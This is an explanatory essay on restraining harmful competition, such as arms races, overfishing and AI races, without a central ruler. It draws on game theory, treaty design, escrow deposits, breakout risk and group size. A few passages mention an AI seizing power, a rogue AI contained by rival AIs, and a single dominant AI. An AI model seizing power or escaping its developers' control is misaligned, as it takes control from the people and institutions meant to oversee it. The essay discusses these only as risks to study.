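# Restraining Harmful Competition Without a Central Ruler: Treaties, Commons and Polycentric Enforcement

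## Competition that nobody chose, and three ways to restrain it

Competition is harmful when each actor gains by taking a step that leaves nearly all of them worse off once everyone has taken it. In an arms race, the standard case, each state adds weapons to get ahead of its neighbors, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. Overfishing works in much the same way, and so might a race between companies to release AI systems before anyone has tested them properly.

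One remedy is a central ruler, a single actor able to impose rules on all the others by force, such as a world government or an AI system strong enough to overrule everybody else. Competitors can instead restrain one another through treaties, shared monitoring and penalties they impose themselves. People have tried this with fisheries, weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with mixed results. Nobody knows whether it could work among AI agents or among states armed with AI.

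### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists call the underlying difficulty a collective action problem, in which whoever takes an action gets the benefit while a whole group shares the harm. The smallest version has two players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

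Each player either cooperates (keeps to a limit, say) or defects (breaks it). With the points that the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses, and the row player's score first, the outcomes are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So defecting pays better either way. The other player can reason identically, and both finish with 1 point when they could have had 3. Promises don't help unless something makes them binding, because a player who believes the promise still does better by defecting. This is a commitment problem: an agreement fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. (All of this assumes that the two meet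 once. If they expect to meet again, fear of retaliation can change the sums.)

Larger groups make the temptation worse. Hear This Idea's 2023 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* gives the example of a hundred herders who share a field. If one herder doubles his take from 1% of the grass to 2%, he gets all of the gain and the field hardly suffers. But if all hundred do the same, they are trying to take twice as much grass as there is.

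### The spread of farming

The herders could at least meet and talk, but some of the largest changes in history happened among people who couldn't. Guive Assadi's main example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, is the rise of agriculture. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering does. Farming societies therefore grew larger, and when growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years almost everyone farmed, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake humans ever made, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake because nobody chose it.

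Assadi concedes in the interview that no one left a record of what they wanted at the time, and the archaeology complicates his example. *Spread of the cycles*, a 2024 paper, reports that early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging. This is compatible with Assadi's account, since farming can produce more food per acre but less per hour of work, but it makes it puzzling that anyone started. The paper's explanation is crowding. Where people are few, foraging yields more for the effort. As numbers rise, each extra forager finds less, while early farmers still have plenty of land to convert, and past a certain density some farming becomes worthwhile. Groups sometimes went back to foraging. On this account, part of the pressure to farm came from a group's own numbers and would have existed even without hostile neighbors.

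The shift may also have been slow, as *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* (2018) argues. If so, it probably came as a series of small steps, each of which gave people slightly more control over their food plants, and nobody taking one of those steps was choosing between two ways of life. Yet the harm lasted. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, a 2022 review, describes food crises, famine and violence as increasingly established threats from the Neolithic onward. The evidence that no one chose this outcome is pretty strong, though there is weaker evidence that war between communities drove it.

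### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi worries that something similar could happen again. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Whether a future qualifies depends on what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand, so it can be evolutionary even if the people who grow up in it like it, and even if it is good. Competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, doesn't count, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied. In one of his hypothetical cases, digital minds can be copied and edited so quickly that competition for work reshapes them into something their makers never wanted.

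A fair objection is that the modern world doesn't look like this, since many countries restrict nuclear power at some economic cost without serious consequences. Assadi replies that wealth is currently growing faster than population, which leaves room for unprofitable choices, but that this may not last. If technology eventually approaches its limits while populations (including digital ones) keep growing, that room disappears.

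He sees only three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a government, if states or other actors agreed on limits and enforced them. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. The Andaman islanders were in roughly this position until farmers had ships that could reach them.

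From this he derives a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are missing, then its probability cannot be smaller than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If you put each factor at 0.7, the product is 0.343, so you should think an evolutionary future is at least 34% likely. To get the bound under 5% with three equal factors, you would have to put each at about 0.37 or lower. Otherwise, you would have to be nearly certain that one particular safeguard will appear. Assadi doesn't defend any specific number, but argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about a future that nobody can predict very well.

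The word "given" matters in the formula because the outcomes are related. The distrust that stops states from forming a world government may also stop them from coordinating, so both failures together are more likely than two independent estimates would suggest. Strong defenses have the opposite effect. They make conquest difficult, so a world without a single government is somewhat more likely to have them. The figure also assumes that humanity survives and that AI systems don't seize power first. If there is a 10% chance of extinction or an AI takeover, 34% falls to about 31%.

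It is also a lower bound because having one of the three safeguards does not guarantee that competition will be restrained. A world government, for example, might leave competition alone, or collapse. Robin Hanson's *Will Design Escape Selection?* adds that parties, cities and nations compete for control of governing institutions, even though people prefer to think of those institutions as designed.

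Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who blogs under his first name, doubts that unrestrained competition must lead somewhere almost no one would have chosen. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) argues that cooperation is itself a strong competitive strategy, because a group that works together beats individuals who fight each other. He thinks friendship, anger at cheats and rules against theft all came out of competition, and that competing AIs might arrive at similar values if they have roughly equal power, gains from trade, and a memory of who cheated.

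I would call this a real dent in the premise if those conditions were secure, and they aren't.

Farming villages cooperated a great deal, but foragers still would not have chosen farming. A competitive race also tends to destroy rough equality of power.

### One ruler or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for restraining competition through a central authority. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagines agents who spend part of their resources on what makes life worth living, alongside rivals who spend everything on growth. A single country could tax the rivals and protect the other agents. But it would then produce less than countries without such a policy and lose ground to them in the long run, so the same selection would happen between countries. Its leaders might drop the policy even sooner if they foresaw this. Only an authority with no outside competitors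 avoids the problem.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can block any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could stop arms races and a scramble for the resources of space.

A central ruler could also go bad, and the whole world would suffer. A badly run state today may fall behind its neighbors, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these correctives works when there are no other states. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, notes that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive. Good founders are only partial protection, because a power that can hold every rival in check is worth capturing, whether by a faction, a dictator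 or a machine.

Without a central ruler, competition may lead the world to an outcome that almost no one wants, but under a ruler everything depends on who that person is and who comes next.

Bostrom defines a singleton broadly, however. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, and even a universal moral code whose followers enforce it by giving one another preferential treatment. His argument therefore supports global coordination, but it doesn't settle whether a single actor must control the use of force.

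Millidge puts the same choice in terms of AI in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026), which compares a world under one dominant AI with a world of many AIs of roughly similar power. If one AI dominates, its makers have a single chance to give it acceptable goals, and everybody has a reason to race to build it. If there are many, developers can learn from the failures of early systems, coming second is survivable, and the other AIs can contain a rogue one, provided that attack isn't much easier than defense. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* likewise suggests that outcomes with several powerful AIs tend to be safer. The drawback of having many AIs is the one Assadi worries about. An AI that spends some of its effort on helping humans may lose out to one that spends everything on expansion.

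Millidge leans toward expecting many competitors rather than a single dominant one. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a lead of a few months can complete very few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals catch up. A leader that can beat any single rival may still lose to several at once, and the rivals have a strong reason to band together, as players do in multiplayer strategy games when one of them pulls far ahead. He holds this view weakly. It depends on AI research continuing at roughly its early 2026 pace, and it would no longer hold if self-improvement became much faster.

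Coalitions like these are a crude form of distributed enforcement, in which the members of an arrangement detect and punish violations themselves, without a higher authority. Polycentric governance is a broader idea, in which many formally independent centers of decision make and enforce rules in overlapping areas. Some centers may have their own police and courts, as states do, as long as none commands all the others. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote multilateral coordination than world government.

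He also admits that the line between them is blurry. A confederation's center acts through its member states, while a federation's center also acts directly on citizens. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and he would be equally unsure about a worldwide version. The line can also move, as it did when the states agreed to replace the Articles with a stronger constitution. An arrangement that began as mutual restraint could therefore become a government without conquest.

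### What an arrangement without a ruler needs

Restraint first requires a limit clear enough that people can tell when someone breaks it. A rule like "Don't overfish" is hard to enforce. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied a fishery in Alanya, Turkey, where each licensed fisher had one numbered spot per day, so anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot.

The less often defectors are caught, the larger the fine needed to deter them. In the payoff table, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 extra points. If the others catch a defector with probability p and impose a fine F, cheating no longer brings a net gain on average once p × F is greater than 2. A fine just above 2 is enough if they catch every violation, but it has to be above 8 if they catch one in four. Detection can be very hard to arrange for weapons, because a state may be unable to prove what it has without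 helping its enemies. In Assadi's example, the United States would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the evidence could make them easier to destroy.

Somebody also has to take on the burden of punishing cheaters, and each member would prefer to leave that to the rest. This free riding is another collective action problem. To get around it in environmental treaties, Jon Hovi and collaborators proposed that members deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. A more speculative idea is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce the deal.

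Some actors never sign. An outsider can get the best score in the table, that of a lone defector among cooperators, without breaking any promise. Members therefore have to make joining worthwhile or penalize staying out. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers help with civilian nuclear power, and withholds it from countries it finds are seeking nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

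The strongest member is harder to restrain. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly instead of fighting. The favored country is now stronger than before, and nothing stops it from demanding more. Any arrangement without a ruler faces some version of this problem. Beren distinguishes between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. While the strongest member can beat each of the others but not all of them together, the rest can still hold it to the rules if they act jointly and before the gap widens. Once it can beat them all at once, it is the central ruler, regardless of the treaty's terms.

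## How the threat of retaliation holds an agreement together

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, nothing deters cheating. Players who expect to meet again can retaliate by cheating too, and fear of losing the other's cooperation may keep both within the agreed limit. Agreements between states depend largely on this threat, since no court can jail a government that breaks one. We can work out when the threat is enough with a little algebra.

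### How much the future has to matter

In the earlier table, a player gets T = 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 when both show restraint, and P = 1 when both defect. Suppose both players follow a severe rule called the grim trigger. They keep to the limit until somebody breaks it, then defect in every later round.

Whether this deters cheating depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth d points today. The factor is lower when players are impatient or doubt there will be a next round. A government that values next year at 95% of this year, and sees a 10% risk that the agreement will lapse by then for unrelated reasons, has a d of about 0.86.

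A player who keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A player who breaks it gets T once and P afterwards, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At d = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and cheating 14. At d = 0.3, cheating is worth more, about 5.4 points compared with about 4.3 for restraint. The threat of retaliation is also believable, at least between two players. Once each expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply, so neither sacrifices anything by punishing.

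In practice cheating takes time to notice. If the cheater collects T for L rounds before the other side reacts, the condition becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition for two states. His lag includes the time needed to detect a violation and respond to it, so fast inspectors don't help much if governments then argue for two years about what to do.

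Detection may also be a matter of luck. Suppose that a cheater comes to light with probability q in each round. One round of cheating gains T − R, and it risks, with probability q, getting P instead of R in every later round. The risk outweighs the gain when

d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

| How cheating comes to light | Smallest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| For certain, after 1 round | 0.50 |
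| For certain, after 4 rounds | 0.84 |
| For certain, after 10 rounds | 0.93 |
| 50% chance each round | 0.67 |
| 25% chance each round | 0.80 |
| 10% chance each round | 0.91 |

If random inspections have a 25% chance of catching a cheater each round, a persistent cheater lasts four rounds on average. Yet the agreement can hold even if its members are slightly less patient than they would need to be if inspections always took four rounds to catch a cheater. Inspectors might catch the cheater right away, when the punishment has hardly been discounted, and this outweighs the chance that they take unusually long.

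Fearon points out that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If a deal gives one player 4 points a round and the other 2, the first will keep it if d is above 0.25, but the second will keep it only if d is above 0.75.

### Many stable arrangements, some of them bad

Retaliation can also support outcomes other than mutual restraint. A group of results called the folk theorem shows, roughly, that players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible pattern of average payoffs in which each gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the table that minimum is 1 point, because a player who always defects never gets less.

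So the players could settle on 3 points each, or on a pattern in which the stronger one breaks the limit every second round and the weaker one tolerates it because resisting would bring permanent conflict. In that pattern, the stronger player averages 4 points and the weaker 1.5. The weaker player still does better than under mutual defection, and will accept the pattern if its d is at least about 0.84. Endless mutual defection is also stable, however patient the players are, because neither player gains by being the only one to hold back.

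In games where players can hurt each other more than they do in ordinary competition, a group could even use the threat of retaliation to hold its members to an agreement that all of them like less than having none. States might, for example, punish any state that stopped arming. The folk theorem shows that a group can enforce an agreement without a ruler, but it gives no reason to expect that the agreement will be good.

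It also does not predict which arrangement the players will end up with. Fearon concludes from this that almost any repeated game of this sort contains a bargaining problem. States have to agree on one of many possible treaties before they can enforce it, and they will disagree about which is best.

### Why a long future also hardens bargaining

Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but Fearon argues that it can also delay the agreement. In his model, two states must choose between two treaties. Both prefer either treaty to none, but each favors a different one and can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. The more the states care about the future, the more each gains from getting its preferred treaty, and the less it loses by waiting.

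If x and y are what one state gets from its better and worse treaty, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of going without a treaty, and r is the rate at which they discount the future, then the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In one of Fearon's examples, a state's gain over having no treaty is 20% larger if it wins the dispute than if it loses. The average delay before states settle is one year with a discount rate of 10% a year, and five years with a rate of 2%. These figures assume the least efficient way of playing the game, so states may well settle sooner.

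The history fits reasonably well. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made their key concessions only when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He knew the arms race was expensive, but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

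The argument's weak point is its assumption that only two treaties are available. If states can choose any compromise between the two, some models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long standoffs. Fearon admits this, and also that he cannot measure discount rates well enough for a proper test. It seems safe to conclude that a long future does not guarantee cooperation, but too strong to say that it usually prevents cooperation.

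His argument exposes a selection bias in the evidence on treaties. States that expect a limit to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously over it, so when fear of cheating is the main obstacle, there is rarely a treaty to study. High compliance rates may partly reflect this bias, and they may also reflect states choosing limits that they would more or less have kept anyway.

Secrets make bargaining harder still. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and there should therefore be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. In the earlier example, one state has a 60% chance of winning. If war would cost each side a tenth of what they are fighting over, any division that gives the favored state between 50% and 70% is better for both than war. But each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other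 does not, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get a larger share. A state could try to prove its strength by explaining how it planned to win, but that might ruin the plan, so it may have to run a real risk of war to be believed.

### Who carries out the punishment

With two players, the victim of cheating is also the one who retaliates. In a larger group, going back to general defection would punish the innocent along with the guilty, so members need a penalty aimed at the cheater, such as a trade ban. That costs the countries imposing it some trade as well. Each would prefer that the others did it, which is known as second-order free riding. (A larger group also means more potential cheats to watch.)

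The members could also treat a failure to punish as a violation and punish that too, which in theory gives everyone a reason to enforce the agreement. This only works if all members expect the others to follow through, and treaties often lack even a workable way to punish the original violation. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre, 2013) describes this problem in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that exceeded its emissions target was supposed to make up the excess in the next period and cut a further 30% of that amount. The offender had to impose this punishment on itself, faced no further penalty if it refused, and could leave the treaty. Canada withdrew in December 2011, and its environment minister justified the decision by saying that staying in would mean transferring $14 billion from Canadian taxpayers to other countries.

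After a violation, the grim trigger keeps both players at 1 point a round, when they could return to 3 by cooperating again. The victim has as much to gain from starting over as the cheater does, and a player who expects the victim to forgive won't be deterred by the threat. Permanent punishment also works badly when monitors make mistakes. If they raise a false alarm in one round out of fifty, the agreement will last fifty rounds on average even if nobody cheats.

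Punishment doesn't have to last forever. With prompt detection and the payoffs above, three rounds of mutual defection deter cheating if d is at least 0.54, and two rounds deter it if d is at least 0.62. One round isn't enough for anyone who discounts the future. Alternatively, the agreement can require the cheater to earn readmission by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 points from that round, so it has no reason to forgive early, and the threat works at any d above about 0.67. Kyoto's 30% surcharge was a penalty of roughly this type, but it didn't give countries a reason to accept it and stay in the treaty.

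### Deposits held in escrow

With the deposits mentioned in the previous section, countries pay the penalty before anyone cheats. Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, propose that each country make a first payment when it ratifies a climate treaty and add to it every year until the period covered by its emissions target begins. Countries that meet their targets get their full deposit back at the end of that period, and the others lose some or all of theirs. Each deposit should be at least as large as the country's cost of meeting its target.

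In the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit has to be as large as the fines worked out earlier, and like them it can deter even players who care nothing about the future. Unlike a fine, a deposit is collected before anyone cheats, so nobody has to persuade the offender to pay. The other members also gain from confiscating it, which largely solves the problem of who will punish. A rule that departing members forfeit their deposits would also have made Canada's exit expensive.

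Deposits are probably the best available answer to ordinary cheating by countries that have already joined, but they do much less to make countries join. Hovi and colleagues argue that a climate treaty must give countries reasons to sign up to deep cuts, to stay, and to comply, because free riders will exploit whichever one is missing. Deposits give countries a reason to stay and comply. But a country that expects to miss its target can avoid the system by not ratifying, and one that is short of cash may be unable to take part. UN climate talks also run by consensus, which lets reluctant countries block strong penalties from the start.

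Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing how much to contribute to a public good. When the agreement required everybody to join, the group came close to the best possible result. Agreements that needed only some of the participants did far worse, and the deposits were sometimes disruptive. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) later found that even deposits too small to deter cheating helped, apparently because paying them assured people that others meant to cooperate. This is encouraging, but states, unlike laboratory participants, can use military force to recover a deposit.

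Assadi suggests that escrow could also secure peace treaties. The custodian becomes a problem there, because it must be strong enough to refuse a great power that wants its money back and impartial enough to resist members who would profit from a guilty verdict. Cryptographic escrow, in which software releases the funds, might avoid relying on a single institution, but someone still has to decide whether a violation took place.

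### When cheating can win the game

Everything so far assumes that the victim is still able to retaliate. Breakout means that a violator gains a decisive advantage before the others can respond. To add it to the model, let b be the chance that one round of cheating wins the game outright, after which the winner gets W points in every round. Otherwise the victim notices after one round and punishes forever. Restraint now requires

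d × [(R − P) − b × (W − P)] ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

Suppose W is 5, as though the winner could exploit the loser forever. A 25% chance of breakout then raises the smallest workable d from 0.5 to 0.67. At a 50% chance, the term in square brackets is zero, and no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. If winning is worth 11 points a round, the term falls to zero at a 20% chance.

Beyond that point, patience makes cheating more attractive, because someone who cares more about the distant future has more to gain from permanent dominance. With W at 5 and a 60% chance of breakout, cheating beats restraint by 2.4 points when d is 0.5, by 5.6 points when d is 0.9, and by almost 42 points when d is 0.99. Deposits are little help here either, since they would have to be worth more than permanent dominance, and a winner might take them back.

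Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a fair duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, because a dead man can't retaliate. States are in a similar position if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose the state with a 60% chance of winning would have a 75% chance if it struck first and a 45% chance if its rival did. It would then want at least 65% of the prize to stay peaceful, but the rival would leave it no more than 55%, so no division would satisfy both.

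Such extreme cases seem rare. Fearon notes that European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages usually shrink the range of workable bargains and make other quarrels more dangerous.

Slower shifts in power have caused more trouble. Imagine a rising state that has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will have a 70% chance from next year on. It would gladly promise to make no new demands, but once it is stronger nothing holds it to that promise. Its rival may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model it does so when

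δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the rival's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor. If war costs the rival as much as one year's control of everything in dispute, the rival attacks whenever δ is above 0.7. Patience again makes war more likely, because a patient rival gives more weight to the long years of weakness ahead. Even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, it may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

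German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to go easy on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

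A rising state can sometimes hand over part of what makes it strong, which may remove the reason to attack it. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some too, and called it compensation. This works for land, but it is less clear what a state could hand over if its advantage lay in knowledge.

### What fast AI progress would strain

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligent AI. Private information is a serious problem because a rival can use satellites to help estimate a country's computing power, but not to see what algorithms are running on it. Those algorithms become harder to judge if developers keep their best systems internal for longer. The essay favors more openness about AI capabilities, but cautions that a state might become more willing to attack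 if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

The essay treats commitment as the greater problem. It gives a more than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is a rough personal judgment, and the b in the breakout condition is lower because it must also include the chance that cheating gets a country there first. If that chance is even, b is 25% or a little more. Patient states could then still keep the agreement if victory were worth 5 points a round, but not if it were worth 11, and control over every other state could easily be worth more than that. But if rivals can catch up within months or band together against the leader, as Beren Millidge expects, b may stay small and ordinary retaliation may still work.

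The speed of progress matters even without breakout, because a six-month delay in detecting a violation is tolerable if a cheater gains little in that time. If progress raised the temptation in the table from 5 points to 9, the smallest workable d would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 with prompt detection, and from 0.84 to 0.93 with a lag of four rounds. Governments could offset this by detecting violations sooner, but they would also have to agree on a response sooner, which is harder to automate than monitoring. Rapid shifts in power would also give the side falling behind a reason to act before the gap widens.

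Finally, fast progress in AI makes it doubtful that today's limits will still matter in five years. Fearon's reasoning suggests that states would then haggle less over the terms, since there is less to win. But they would also have less reason to keep the agreement, because future cooperation would be worth less to them. AI systems might eventually help make promises binding, by improving lie detection or by refusing to help one country overpower another. Until such systems exist and rivals trust them, an agreement on AI would have to rely on quick detection of violations, a prompt response, and limits strict enough that a single violation can't decide the contest.

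## How the number of capable actors changes the bargain

Two patient actors who spot cheating quickly can hold each other to a limit. But most limits worth having involve more than two capable actors, meaning states, companies or AI systems that could carry out the restricted activity by themselves. Each additional actor tends to make an agreement harder to reach and to police, though how much harder depends on the activity.

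The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that catching cheaters costs $10 a year and is worth $100 to the group as a whole. If five members share the benefit equally, each gets $20, so any one of them would gain even by paying the full cost alone. If fifty share it, each gets $2 and nobody will pay alone. Olson concluded that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members want. He assumed that members act in their own interests and that all of them benefit whether or not they paid. A large group can still act if it can reward contributors individually or penalize those who don't contribute.

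Cheats are also harder to identify when there are many countries. If two countries share a fishery and the catch is too high, each knows who is responsible, but if fifty share it, each has 49 suspects. Bargaining is slower as well, because fifty countries form 1,225 pairs, each with its own relationship to manage, while two countries form only one.

Larger groups often face different payoffs too, so it is hard to tell how much group size itself matters. To isolate its effect, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two to nine, keeping the rewards for unanimous cooperation and for being the only defector the same at every size. In theory, the same amount of patience was enough to sustain cooperation in every group. Yet players in pairs cooperated 57% of the time, and players in groups of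 nine only 13%. Pairs and trios learned to cooperate as the session went on, but larger groups didn't.

The likely reason is doubt about the other players. If you think each of them is as likely to cooperate as not, the chance of full cooperation is 1 in 2 in a pair but only 1 in 256 in a group of nine. Under their formula, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier table, cooperating becomes the better bet at a discount factor of 0.6 for two players, 0.75 for three and 0.995 for nine. The minimum at which cooperation can work at all stays at 0.5. Players in the larger groups could see how many people had defected but not who, whereas governments can often tell who defected. Letting players cooperate partially, using a slider, made things worse, which is a point in favor of clear-cut limits.

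### The smallest group that gains by restraint

Restraint can benefit those who practise it even if not everybody joins. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) defined k as the smallest number of actors who, by holding back, end up better off than if nobody had. His model assumes that everyone faces the same either-or choice, that payoffs depend only on how many people choose each way, and that each person does best by not holding back. The actors who don't hold back therefore gain more than those who do.

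Newcomers make cooperation harder in some cases but not in others. If a few shipowners pay for a lighthouse, it does them no harm when more ships use it for free, so k, the smallest number who gain by cooperating even if nobody else does, stays the same. A bigger population may even help, because it is more likely to include someone rich or keen enough to pay. In whaling, by contrast, if enough crews hunt without limit, no group of restrained whalers can come out ahead, whatever its size. Schelling also imagines a harbor that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. With 100 owners, 90 can solve the problem by each operating a third of the time, which puts 30 of their ships on the water alongside the 10 that ignore the scheme. With 120 owners, all of them have to take part.

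Safety research that AI developers paid for jointly would be like a lighthouse, because it would still be useful if some developers didn't contribute. An agreement not to build some dangerous system would put them in a position closer to the whalers', since a single outsider might undo the benefit.

A group with k members isn't necessarily stable. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the smaller group has its own collective action problem, which resentment of the free riders can aggravate. Schelling shows that a group can also be too large, in the sense that once enough actors have committed to restraint, those left outside may gain nothing by forming a second group.

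### Why large treaties often achieve little

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to examine how many countries will stay in a treaty that no third party can enforce. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behavior of outsiders together. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which countries can renegotiate after a violation. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than they would achieve without one.

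Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derives a similar result with simpler mathematics. The countries in the model are identical and extremely patient, and none can be excluded from the benefits of the others' restraint. Each cooperating country adds b to every defector's payoff and d to every cooperator's, and bears a cost c. If z countries cooperate, each defector therefore gets bz and each cooperator gets dz − c.

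With five countries, b and d at 3, and c at 4, each country would get 11 points if all five cooperated. But only two will sign the treaty. They get 2 points each, and the three outsiders get 6 each. A third country would get 5 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the two signatories left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing, so they stay in.

The folk theorem seems to offer a way out, since it applies to groups of any size. Barrett's answer is that a large group wouldn't go through with the retaliation. To punish one country, all the others have to stop cooperating while it makes amends, and they lose the benefit of one another's restraint. Each gets only b during the punishment, when they could forgive the offender and go back to getting dN − c, where N is the number of countries. The threat is therefore believable only if

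N ≤ (b + c) / d

With the numbers above, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is 2. With b and d at 1 and c at 149, it is 150. But full cooperation among 150 countries is then worth only 1 point to each, compared with 446 under the first set of numbers. So in the model, very large treaties can be sustained mainly where they make little difference.

Broken promises are only part of the trouble. Barrett also considers countries that always keep the treaties they sign, and when b equals d the limit on numbers is exactly the same, because a country can still decline to sign. A benefit that members can withhold from outsiders can change the result. The Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with countries that stayed out of it, and Kyoto had nothing comparable.

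Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson also concluded in 1988, using an evolutionary model, that reciprocity was unlikely to evolve in large groups. In their model, successful strategies spread, and reciprocators cooperate if enough of the group cooperated in the last round. Strict reciprocators, who cooperate only if nearly everyone did, hardly ever end up in a group that meets this condition while they are still rare, and tolerant ones are easy to exploit.

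Boyd has since softened this conclusion. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, argue that the earlier models underestimated the chance that several cooperators would land in the same group. With a more realistic pattern of migration, tolerant reciprocators can begin to spread if group members are modestly related, but strict ones still need close relatives around them. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, reports that the result also changes if individuals adjust to the group's average contribution instead of stopping altogether, although being able to adjust did not help the laboratory players with sliders. States don't reproduce, so these findings probably matter less for treaties than for populations of AI agents, whose developers may copy the best performers.

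### How a 1% risk adds up

If each actor has a 99% chance of complying each year, independently of the others, the chance that N actors all comply for t years is 0.99^(N × t). The last column shows the same calculation with a 0.1% yearly risk of non-compliance per actor.

| Number of actors | All comply for ten years, 1% risk | All comply for ten years, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% |
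| 5 | 61% | 95% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 61% |

Fifty actors who are each as reliable as the original two will almost certainly produce a violation within the decade. To match the pair's 82% chance of avoiding one, each actor would need a yearly risk of about 0.04%, 25 times lower than before. Better deterrence can greatly reduce each actor's risk, but that risk has to fall in proportion to the number of actors just to keep the overall risk the same.

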